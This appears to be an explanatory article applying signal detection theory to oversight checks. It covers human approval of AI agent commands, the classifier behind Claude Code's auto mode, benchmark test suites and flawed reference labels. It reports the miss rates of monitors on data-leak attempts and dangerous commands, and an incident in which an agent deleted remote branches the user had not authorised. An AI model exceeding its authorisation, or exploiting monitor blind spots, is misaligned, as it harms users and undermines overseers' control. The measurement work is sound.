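# How automated checking tools change error detection in oversight, and how to measure the change

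## How the errors of a check are counted

A check is a judgement on whether a piece of work contains a certain kind of error, made so that somebody can stop or correct the work in time. Programmers read each other's code changes for bugs, radiologists read mammograms for signs of cancer, auditors test transactions for misstatements, and referees read manuscripts for mistakes. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and editing files, and its users check its work by approving or refusing the steps it proposes.

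Organisations are handing many of these checks to automated tools. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to necessity, because generative AI produces work far faster than people can check it. The new checker may be better or worse than the old one at telling faulty work from sound work. It may also have a lower or higher threshold for flagging work, whatever its skill. A checker that flags twice as much will usually catch more errors even if it is no better at recognising them, and an organisation that counts only the errors caught will mistake this for an improvement.

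Psychologists and statisticians developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to separate skill from readiness. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces the idea to Gustav Fechner, who argued in 1860 that people misjudge which of two weights is heavier because random noise in the nervous system sometimes makes the lighter one feel heavier, not because they are guessing. The theory has since spread to lie detection, medical diagnosis, industrial inspection and jury decisions. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task.

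### Who does the checking

An item is a single thing to be checked, such as an action, a code change, a scan or a transaction. An organisation can have items checked by people without a tool, by a tool without people, or by people who can see the tool's verdicts.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users had to click "approve" a great deal, and over time they stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Auto mode gives that decision to an automated check, and in August 2026 Anthropic made it the default on several of its subscription plans.

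A radiologist who reads a scan on which software has already marked suspicious spots is working in the mixed arrangement. Detection rates here need to be labelled as either unaided (what people achieve without the tool) or assisted (what they achieve with it). The assisted rate can't be calculated from the unaided rate and the tool's own record, because the tool's output changes how people look. For example, they may follow the tool when it is wrong or overlook what it did not flag, a tendency known as automation bias.

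### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

An item is faulty if it contains the kind of error the check is meant to find, and sound otherwise. The checker either flags it or passes it. That gives four outcomes: a hit (faulty and flagged), a miss (faulty and passed), a false alarm (sound and flagged) and a correct pass (sound and passed). Counting these outcomes requires knowing which items are faulty. In practice, evaluators score checkers against a reference verdict, which is the best available judgement on each item.

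Suppose an organisation has 10,000 items, of which 100 are faulty. Its people flag 70 of the faulty items and 990 of the 9,900 sound ones. Two tools are on offer to replace them, with these results on the same items:

| | People | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 70 | 85 | 85 |
| Misses | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| False alarms | 990 | 1,980 | 495 |
| Correct passes | 8,910 | 7,920 | 9,405 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 85% | 85% |
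| Miss rate | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Precision | 6.6% | 4.1% | 14.7% |

The detection rate is the share of faulty items that the checker flags. Doctors call it sensitivity, computer scientists call it recall, and psychologists call it the hit rate. The miss rate is the share of faulty items that the checker doesn't flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the checker flags, though doctors usually report specificity instead, which is the share of sound items it doesn't flag. The miss rate is one minus the detection rate, and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate, so the detection and false-alarm rates are enough to describe how a checker treats faulty and sound items.

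Precision is the share of flagged items that were faulty. For the people in the example, it is 70 out of 1,060. Low precision is easy to confuse with a high false-alarm rate because both involve false alarms, but precision is a share of the flagged items, while the false-alarm rate is a share of the sound items. Tool A flags 20% of sound items, yet 96% of its alarms are false.

### Why most alarms are false when errors are rare

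The gap comes from the base rate, the share of all items that are faulty, which is 1% in the example. With 99 sound items for every faulty one, even a small false-alarm rate applies to a very large pile. In symbols, with D for the detection rate, F for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate:

precision = D·b / (D·b + F·(1 − b))

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. If D and F stay where they are and only the base rate moves, precision goes as follows:

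| Base rate | People | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 81.0% | 94.4% |
| 10% | 43.8% | 32.1% | 65.4% |
| 1% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 14.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Tool B is the same tool in every row. A supplier who tests it on a set where half the items are faulty can truthfully report that 94% of its alarms are real, but a customer with one faulty item in a thousand will find that 98% of its alarms are false. For half of all alarms to be real at a base rate of 1%, the detection rate has to be 99 times the false-alarm rate, so a tool that catches 85% of faulty items would need a false-alarm rate below 0.9%.

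*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an experiment by Manzey and colleagues (2014) that shows the same arithmetic with human participants. People ran a simulated chemical plant with the help of an imperfect alarm, whose fixed properties correspond to a detection rate of about 80% and a false-alarm rate of about 40%. The experimenters changed only how often something was wrong, which varied the alarm's precision from 10% to 90%. When precision was low and participants could not verify alarms, they left many unanswered.

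The opposite figure, the share of passed items that are sound, has a weakness of its own when errors are rare, because it is high even without checking. In the example, 99.7% of the items that people pass are sound, compared with 99% if nobody had checked anything.

### Evidence and threshold

Signal detection theory separates a checker's skill from its readiness to flag, which none of these rates does. It assumes that a checker examining an item arrives at some amount of evidence that the item is faulty. In a person, this evidence is an inner impression of how suspicious the item looks, while a tool may produce a numerical score that anyone can read. The model below follows Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*.

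Faulty items produce more evidence of a fault than sound ones on average, but some sound code looks odd and some faulty code looks normal. A plot of how often each amount of evidence occurs therefore has two overlapping bell-shaped curves, one for sound items and one further to the right for faulty items. The checker flags every item whose evidence exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the fraction of the area under the faulty curve that lies to the right of the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the same fraction for the sound curve.

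Both rates now depend on the distance between the humps and the position of the threshold. The distance is called the checker's discrimination and is written d′, pronounced "d-prime". Moving the threshold left raises both detection and false alarms, and moving it right lowers both. Detection can rise while false alarms fall only if the humps move apart or become narrower.

Both quantities come out of the two rates with the help of the function z, which turns a share into a distance on the bell curve. It gives the point, in standard deviations from the centre, below which that share of the curve lies: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.10) is −1.28. Every spreadsheet has it (in Excel it is NORM.S.INV). Then

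d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where c is the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the humps.

If the centre of the sound hump is at 0, the people in the example must have a threshold 1.282 standard deviations to the right of it, because they flag 10% of sound items. They flag 70% of faulty items, so the centre of the faulty hump must be another 0.524 to the right of the threshold. The distance between the two centres, d′, is therefore 1.282 + 0.524 = 1.806. A d′ of 0 would mean that the checker cannot tell faulty items from sound ones. The midpoint between the centres is at 0.903, and c is the threshold's distance above it, 0.379. A positive c means that the checker leans towards passing items, and a negative c means that it leans towards flagging them.

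| | d′ | c | Area under the ROC curve | Detection rate if set to 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.81 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 70% |
| Tool A | 1.88 | −0.10 | 0.91 | 72% |
| Tool B | 2.68 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 92% |

Tool A's d′ is nearly the same as the people's, but its threshold is lower. If the people had lowered theirs until they flagged 20% of sound items, as Tool A does, they would have caught 83 of the 100 faulty ones, against Tool A's 85. So 13 of Tool A's 15 extra catches come from flagging more items, and the organisation could have had them without buying a tool. Tool B discriminates better. It also catches 85 faulty items, but with a quarter of Tool A's false alarms.

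A lower threshold can still be worthwhile, because the best threshold depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give a numerical illustration in which reviewers are out of practice when their automated checker breaks down. They detect 21.5% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 50.6% at a rate of 20%. The d′ is 0.86 in both cases, so detection more than doubles without any improvement in the reviewers' ability to check.

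Confusing a change in threshold with a change in sensitivity leads to the wrong remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov report that when factory inspectors catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, as they often do, the usual cause is a change in threshold, which calls for different remedies than tired eyes would. They also describe how radiologists in the 1940s were troubled to find that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. This was partly because the colleagues had different thresholds, and radiologists were later told to read all images with a low threshold first and then re-read the positive ones with a high threshold.

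### The ROC curve and the area under it

One pair of rates describes a checker at only one threshold. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives a curve that climbs from the bottom left corner, where the checker flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. Engineers named it the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If a checker can't tell errors from correct work, its curve is the diagonal between those corners. A better checker's curve bulges further towards the top left.

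For a tool that outputs a score, trying each cut-off in turn gives the curve. For people, the usual method is to ask for a rating instead of a yes or no, say from 1 (surely sound) to 6 (surely faulty). Counting only the 6s as flags gives one point, counting the 5s and 6s gives the next, and so on, so six grades give five points.

The area under the curve summarises discrimination in one number between 0.5 (no better than chance) and 1 (perfect). It is the probability that the checker picks out the faulty item when shown one faulty and one sound item side by side. Under the model's assumptions, it equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a distance back into a share. This formula gives the areas in the example. The drawback of the area is that it averages over all thresholds, including many that no organisation would use. For a tool that has to keep false alarms below 1%, only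 the far left edge of the curve is relevant.

Plotting the example also shows that the verdict on Tool B is better supported than the verdict on Tool A. Tool B's point is above and to the left of the people's point. An ROC curve never falls as it moves to the right, so no curve can pass through both points, and Tool B must discriminate better whatever shape the humps have. Tool A's point is above and to the right of the people's point, so it could be on the people's curve, slightly above it or slightly below it. The answer depends on the curve's shape between the two points, and with only one pair of rates for each checker, that shape has to come from the model's assumptions.

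### When the two humps are not equally wide

The assumptions are that both humps are normally distributed (bell-shaped) and have the same standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov call the second assumption particularly suspect. It might fail in checking work because, if some errors are glaring and others subtle, faulty items will vary more than sound ones.

d′ therefore no longer stays constant when the threshold moves. Suppose that the faulty hump is one and a half times as wide as the sound one and that its centre lies 2 units to the right. For the same checker with the same ability, the formula gives a d′ of 1.88 at a false-alarm rate of 5%, 1.76 at 10% and 1.61 at 20%. This variation is larger than the difference between the people and Tool A (1.81 against 1.88), so the data show no clear difference in discrimination between them.

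Testing for equal spread requires ratings or scores, not just yes-or-no verdicts. Converting both coordinates of each ROC point with z puts the axes in standard deviations, and the points should then fall on a straight line. The slope of that line equals the spread of the sound items divided by the spread of the faulty ones. A slope of 1 means equal spread, and the lopsided checker just described would give 0.67. When the slope is clearly different from 1, the area under the curve is the safer measure. It equals Φ(intercept/√(1 + slope²)), which is 0.87 for the lopsided checker at every threshold.

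If a checker catches all 25 faulty items in a small test, its detection rate is 1, and d′ has no finite value because z(1) is infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of faulty items and to the number of sound items, before calculating the rates. The detection rate in this example then becomes 25.5 out of 26, or 98%.

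### A person with the tool's verdict

The model needs an extension for people who check with a tool's help, because there are then two detectors. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) gives the person and the tool separate d′ values. A person working alone does best with a single threshold, but one who knows the tool's verdict should use two, a lower one for items the tool flagged and a higher one for items it passed. In the example, 14.7% of the items Tool B flags are faulty, compared with 0.16% of those it passes, so a flagged item needs far less further evidence to justify an alarm.

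*Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead defines the task as telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and the threshold as a general inclination to accept what the AI recommends. Having no inclination either way works best if the person and the AI are about equally accurate, but leaning towards acceptance helps if the AI is more accurate. This is a valid use of the theory, but its d′ measures how well people distinguish correct from incorrect advice, not faulty from sound items, so the two d′ values cannot be compared.

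### What accuracy, approval rates and catches leave open

Organisations seldom report d′. They report how often the checker was right, how many items it let through, or how many problems it found. Here are those figures for the example, with a useless tool added that never flags anything:

| | People | Tool A | Tool B | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 1% faulty | 90% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
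| Accuracy, 50% faulty | 80% | 82.5% | 90% | 50% |
| Items approved, 1% faulty | 89% | 79% | 94% | 100% |
| Faulty items found, of 100 | 70 | 85 | 85 | 0 |

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, ranks the useless tool first when errors are rare. It also ranks the people above Tool A at a base rate of 1% and below it at 50%, although neither checker has changed. The order switches at 40%. Wixted gives an example that does not depend on rare errors. On a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces, one person recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16% of the new ones, while another recognises 98% and wrongly claims to know 50%. The first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, yet both have a d′ of 2.0.

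The same thing happens when AI systems do the checking. Chen and colleagues had five language models judge restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's stated requirements, and always showed them the review that exposed the fault. They varied how much detail the recommending assistant gave about its own diligence. Where the reviews did not state which restaurant they described, accuracy fell from 80% with no account of diligence to 70% with a detailed one. The drop came from false alarms, which rose from 39% to 60%, while detection stayed at 99% or higher. c went from −0.94 to −1.59, meaning that the models had become readier to flag sound recommendations. The reported d′ values, from 2.25 to 2.68, give no sign that discrimination declined. They don't prove that it stayed constant, because with detection so close to 100%, a handful of misses would shift d′ by several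 tenths.

The threshold can also change while accuracy stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others had various kinds of AI assistance that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but participants who received a recommendation had a threshold 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those without AI, meaning that they said "present" on less evidence. The shift in threshold is a firmer finding than the lack of a difference in d′, because each person made only 20 judgements, half of them in training, and the study could have missed a modest difference in d′.

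Approval rates are even weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that manual review can become habitual. That may well be true, but the figure cannot establish it, and Anthropic notes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous, a perfect checker would approve 99%. A user who refuses all 100 along with 200 harmless ones approves 97%, but so does a user who refuses 3% at random and stops only about 3 of the dangerous ones.

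The number of problems found is the figure most likely to appear in a success story, and in the example it is the same for Tool A and Tool B. It can also rise when the checker hasn't changed. If the number of faulty items rises from 100 to 121, the same people, still detecting 70% of them, will find about 85 instead of 70.

Distinguishing a change in discrimination from a change in threshold therefore requires both the rate at which a checker flags faulty items and the rate at which it flags sound ones. Measuring both rates requires a test that includes items known to be faulty and items known to be sound. On a test containing only faulty items, a checker that flags everything gets a perfect score. Wixted remarks that researchers still test with only one kind of item surprisingly often.

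## Building a set of cases with known answers

Before collecting cases, an organisation has to decide which error it is testing for. Gan and Gan recommend writing down the class of error, the deadline for detecting it, and the information reviewers would still have if the tool were unavailable.

For an AI agent, the definition of a fault has to refer to what the user authorised; "dangerous command" would be too vague a class. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. The same command would have been sound if the user had asked for those branches to be deleted from the server. Whoever labels the cases must therefore see the user's request as well as the command.

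Severity matters too. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers (the people who decide what enters an open-source project) to review code changes written by AI and give a reason for each rejection. The reasons ranged from poor style to breaking other code to not fixing the problem. Whether a clumsy but working change counts as faulty depends on whether the check enforces house style or only looks for bugs. A single detection rate across all severities can also mislead, because a checker that catches all 90 style faults in a set but none of its 10 bugs has a detection rate of 90%.

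A detection counts only if it comes before the deadline. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a classifier check, because users can review those edits later through version control. Most shell commands go to the classifier before they run, and an alarm raised a minute after a command has deleted a production database counts as a miss.

### Natural, seeded and synthetic errors

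Errors from real work have the right mix of obvious and subtle faults, but they are rare. At a base rate of 1%, someone would have to examine about 10,000 items to find 100 faulty ones. It is easier to collect errors that people have already found, but that leaves out the errors everybody overlooked, so the collection provides little evidence of whether a tool would catch those. For example, the 52 real actions in Anthropic's test of its classifier came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

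Later outcomes partly solve this problem. When a tumour grows, a bug causes an outage, or a customer disputes a transaction, the fault is revealed whatever the checker thought at the time. But this can take years, and errors that look harmless may never be discovered. Acting on a flag can also destroy the evidence. If a programmer rewrites the flagged code, nobody learns whether the original would have failed, so outcomes are better for identifying misses than false alarms.

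When natural errors are too rare, Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors, called seeded errors, in otherwise sound items. Software testers have long planted faults in programs, nuclear operators practise on simulated emergencies, and researchers have put mistakes into manuscripts to test peer reviewers. The experimenter starts with items that reviewers have verified, plants one error of the chosen class in some of them, records each error's location, and gives the checker the altered and unaltered items in random order. If the checker finds 26 of 40 planted errors, its detection rate for that class is 65%.

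Verifying the unaltered items matters because an unnoticed natural error in one would make a correct flag look like a false alarm. The checker should also report what is wrong, since it may flag an altered item for a reason unrelated to the planted error.

Results from planted errors apply only to the classes of error planted. A reviewer who spots every plus sign changed to a minus may never notice that a program lacks a required feature. Planted errors can also be easier to find than natural ones of the same class. If an experimenter changes a line of code but not the comment above it, the contradiction reveals the error, whereas a programmer who misunderstood the task would probably have got both wrong.

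Synthetic attacks, which a person or a model invents from scratch, can be counted in the same way and may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to leak data, compared with 17% of the 52 real actions. The two sets contain different kinds of error, so this difference doesn't show that generated cases are easier.

### When experts disagree

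With natural cases, someone has to decide which items are faulty, and often there is no definitive answer. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* notes that radiologists agree poorly even on chest X-rays, the most common radiological image, and that the only possible reference is often another reading of the same image. Researchers typically treat the original report or a panel's majority opinion as the truth.

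Specialists also disagree about the right answer. In *A deep learning model for automated identification of age-related macular degeneration atrophy*, two groups of clinicians judged whether the same 200 eye scans showed a particular kind of tissue loss. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI model's kappa was 0.57 with one group and 0.56 with the other. If researchers had treated one group's labels as the truth, they would have counted some of the model's answers as errors even though the other group gave the same answers.

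More labellers and a procedure for settling disputes make the reference more reliable. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* that experts usually regard adjudication (discussion until everyone agrees) as the best method, although few had compared it with the alternatives. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered 167 datasets for testing AI on eye images. Of these, 17% were labelled by one grader, 26% by two, and 25% by three or more, while the remaining third didn't specify a number.

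Leaving out the hard cases makes the test easier than the real work. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* excluded most images that either the algorithm or the human grader considered too poor to grade. Its results therefore apply to gradable images, and a clinic would need a separate figure for the rest.

### How a wrong reference distorts the scores

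Take the earlier example of 10,000 items, 100 of them faulty. Suppose the reference correctly labels every faulty item but also labels 1% of the sound ones as faulty, at random. That adds 99 sound items to the 100 faulty ones, so about half of the "faulty" items are fine:

| | True detection rate | Measured detection rate | True d′ | Measured d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 40% | 1.81 | 1.03 |
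| Tool B | 85% | 45% | 2.68 | 1.52 |
| Perfect checker | 100% | 50% | no finite value | no finite value |

When errors are rare, a reference that is right 99% of the time can make a perfect checker appear to miss half of all errors, because it labels some sound items as faulty. Labelling faulty items as sound does less harm if the mistakes are random. Suppose people catch 70 of 100 faulty items. If the reference labels a random 20 of the 100 as sound, people will still catch about 70% of the remaining 80. But the mistakes are unlikely to be random, because errors that are hard for the checker are usually hard for the adjudicators too. If all 20 are among the 30 that people missed, their measured detection rate rises to 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. When errors are rare, it therefore helps to have a second adjudicator re-examine every item labelled faulty, since there are few of them, and a random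 sample of the others.

An automated reference needs the same scrutiny. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, measured how often language models recommend products that don't exist in a shop's catalogue. A program called a matcher decides whether a recommended title corresponds to a catalogue entry. On the same recommendations for Amazon's toy catalogue, the choice of matcher changed the share of titles counted as invented by more than a factor of ten.

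Ravikumar checked six candidate matchers against 201 human judgments and chose a language model. It was wrong on 24 titles, about one in eight, accepting 8 that the human rejected and rejecting 16 that the human accepted. Because these mistakes partly cancel out, its estimate of the share of real titles was only 4 percentage points too low. It could therefore estimate an overall rate despite its mistakes on individual titles.

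If the reference's own detection rate D and false-alarm rate F are known, a standard correction estimates the true share of faulty items:

true share = (share flagged − F) / (D − F)

The people in the example flag 10.6% of items, and (0.106 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) gives the correct 1%. But estimating F at 11% instead of 10% would have made the answer negative. Ravikumar ran into this problem on a film catalogue, where the human had labelled only three titles as invented. Three of the four corrected rates were negative.

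### When a test suite is the checker

Automated checks also decide the scores in SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks that measure how well AI models fix software. The model receives a description of a real problem from an open-source project and writes a patch, a proposed change to the code. The project's test suite then passes or fails the patch. Each patch is an item, and the test suite is the checker. The checker raises a false alarm when it fails a correct patch and misses an error when it passes a bad one.

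OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tests from the original benchmark. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) then re-examined 138 of those 500, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team re-verified any fault they reported.

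At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One suite tested fixes for three bugs, although the description specified only one. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

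The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. That is still above the 5% to 10% that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated, partly because project maintainers had accepted the original fixes into their projects. Their acceptance shows that one solution was acceptable, but not that the tests would accept a different correct solution.

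OpenAI's sample of failures would also seldom include tests that are too lenient, because such tests let models succeed. METR, by contrast, gave maintainers 296 AI-written patches, almost all of which had passed the tests. It concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even after adjusting for inconsistency among maintainers. Many of the rejected patches had only style problems, which the tests don't check, but others didn't fix the bug.

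METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. That seems to contradict OpenAI's result, but with only 27 problems, the 95% confidence interval for the share of problems affected runs from about 1% to 18%.

OpenAI initially recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems and objected that many of the tests barely checked the required behaviour. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but the tests always supplied one. Another suite required a wrong answer because the project had accidentally programmed "is not one of" to mean the same as "is one of". The benchmark had copied the project's tests from before the fix.

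In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731), while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers formed their own opinion of each task before seeing the automated analysis. Neither the researcher nor the engineers reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both figures leave out any broken tasks among those.

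A language model used as a checker may have been trained on the answers to published test cases. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 could reproduce some of SWE-bench Verified's reference solutions from memory, and that it had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. An organisation should therefore keep its test cases private and add new ones regularly.

### References that depend on the checker

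Past approvals are the easiest reference to obtain, since the organisation already has them on file, but using them assumes that the people were right. If the people in the example were scored against their own verdicts, they would have a detection rate of 100% and no false alarms. A perfect checker would flag only 70 of the 1,060 items that they flagged, so its detection rate would be 6.6%, and the 30 errors they had missed would count as its false alarms.

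METR tested how far past approvals can be trusted. Among the patches it gave maintainers to review, it included 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged, without saying where any patch came from. The maintainers approved 68% of the 47. The other 32% were not necessarily faulty, because the maintainers couldn't run the usual automated checks and standards may have changed since the original decision. METR saw the rejections as a sign of subjectivity, since most of the patches were close to acceptable. Either way, a tool that matched every original decision would have disagreed with about a third of the new ones.

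The problem is subtler when adjudicators look only at disagreements. The scoping review of eye-imaging AI found that some studies with a single human grader did this, and the diabetic retinopathy study accepted the shared grade when the algorithm and the human agreed on unadjudicated images. This saves a lot of work, but any error that the human and the tool both make becomes part of the reference. If the people and Tool B in the example err independently, they agree wrongly on about 50 sound items and 4 or 5 faulty ones, which raises the people's measured detection rate from 70% to 82% and Tool B's from 85% to 93%. The inflation is worse if they tend to make the same mistakes. Adjudicating a random sample of the agreements would reveal the inflation.

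Adjudicators who see the tool's verdicts can also copy its mistakes into the reference answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 online workers labeled excerpts from community discussions by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a language model and could accept or ignore them. The researchers then used the majority label from five workers as the reference for scoring the model.

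GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. (F1 combines precision and the detection rate in one number, with a maximum of 1.) GPT-4's own labels were the same in both cases. Another model, Llama, went from 0.44 to 0.79. The task was subjective and the workers weren't experts, so the effect may be smaller for clear-cut errors. Some suggestions may have improved the labels, but nobody could tell that from the higher score, since it would have risen even if the workers had copied the model's mistakes.

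Even when the tool's verdict is hidden from the human, the tool can bias the labels if it chooses what the human sees. In an early round of Ravikumar's study, the human judged whether a title was real by choosing from catalogue entries that the matcher under test had retrieved. If the matcher missed a genuine entry, the human never saw it either. As a result, the matcher appeared to recognise 100% of real titles on the catalogue where it made the most mistakes. Ravikumar discarded those labels and built a separate search. The same problem would arise if a radiologist judged only the spots that the software had marked.

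### How many cases

The uncertainty in d′ depends on the number of faulty cases, n₁, and the number of sound cases, n₀. Gan and Gan use a standard approximation for its standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value):

standard error = √[ D(1 − D) / (n₁·φ(z(D))²) + F(1 − F) / (n₀·φ(z(F))²) ]

Here D and F are the detection and false-alarm rates, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the given point. For a checker that detects 50% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%, φ is 0.399 for the detection rate and 0.103 for the false-alarm rate. With 100 cases of each kind, the terms under the root are 0.016 and 0.045, so the standard error is about 0.25. The checker's true d′ is 1.64, but 95% of such tests would give a result between about 1.2 and 2.1.

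| Faulty cases | Sound cases | Standard error of d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.12 |

Adding sound cases helps more here than adding faulty ones, because 100 sound cases produce only about five false alarms. Three false alarms would give a z of −1.88 and seven would give −1.48, so a chance difference of four alarms changes d′ by 0.4. Sound cases are also usually easier to find. The formula assumes independent judgements, so having ten people judge the same 20 faulty items is not equivalent to having 200 faulty items.

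The number of cases needed depends on the size of the difference the organisation wants to detect. If each checker in the example had its own test set of 100 faulty and 100 sound items, Tool B's advantage over the people would be 0.88, with a margin of error of 0.66, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Tool A's advantage is only 0.07, and even with about 6,700 items of each kind per checker, the margin of error would be as large as the advantage.

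A test set can contain a much higher share of faulty items than real work does, which saves effort. Evaluators then have to recalculate precision for the real base rate, and the people checking the set may flag items more readily once they notice that faults are common.

The same caution applies to a miss rate on its own. With m misses in n faulty cases and p = m/n, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

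[ p + 1.92/n ± 1.96·√( p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n² ) ] / (1 + 3.84/n)

Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives a confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Narrowing that to plus or minus 5 percentage points would take about 220 cases. Even a checker that missed nothing in 50 cases could have a true miss rate of 7%. Splitting the cases by class or severity widens the intervals. If 200 faulty cases are divided evenly among ten classes, each class has 20, and 3 misses in 20 are compatible with any miss rate from 5% to 36%.

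## Comparing people and the tool on the same cases

Once an organisation has test cases and reference verdicts, it can have its people and the tool check the same cases and compare the results. The cases must be the same because detection rates depend heavily on how hard the errors are to find. If people check last year's real incidents while the supplier tests the tool on invented ones, any gap in detection rates could be due entirely to the difference in cases.

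Sharing the items (a paired design) also reduces the margin of error. Suppose people catch 70 of 100 faulty items and a tool catches 85. If each had its own 100 items, the difference of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of 11.4 points. On a shared set, an overlap table might look like this:

| | Tool flags | Tool passes |
|---|---|---|
| People flag | 69 | 1 |
| People pass | 16 | 14 |

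Only the 17 items on which they disagree help to decide which checker detects more, and 16 of those favour the tool. If the tool alone catches t of n faulty items and people alone catch p, then

difference = (t − p) / n

standard error = √[ t + p − (t − p)²/n ] / n

The standard error here is 3.8 points, which gives a margin of error of 7.5 points. The evaluator needs a second table like this one for the sound items, to compare false alarms.

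Testing people is harder to set up than testing the tool. An evaluator who warns reviewers about planted errors, gives them unlimited time and makes half the items faulty will measure people at their best. To decide whether to replace an existing check, an organisation needs to know how people perform at their normal workload, with errors as rare as usual. Measuring this takes many sessions, because a reviewer who sees one faulty item per session provides only one observation of detection each time.

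### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic ran such a comparison before it made auto mode the default in August 2026. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

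Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with the length of the session.

Hiding one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones imitates real work much better than a quiz about dangerous commands would. But because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the early and late figures come from different people. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the late group could contain more hasty testers. Randomly assigning the dangerous command's position would rule this out only if every tester worked long enough to reach the assigned position. Anthropic doesn't describe how the study chose the position.

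### What people added to the classifier

Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the overlap table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

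Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands. Adding the human check back would therefore raise detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

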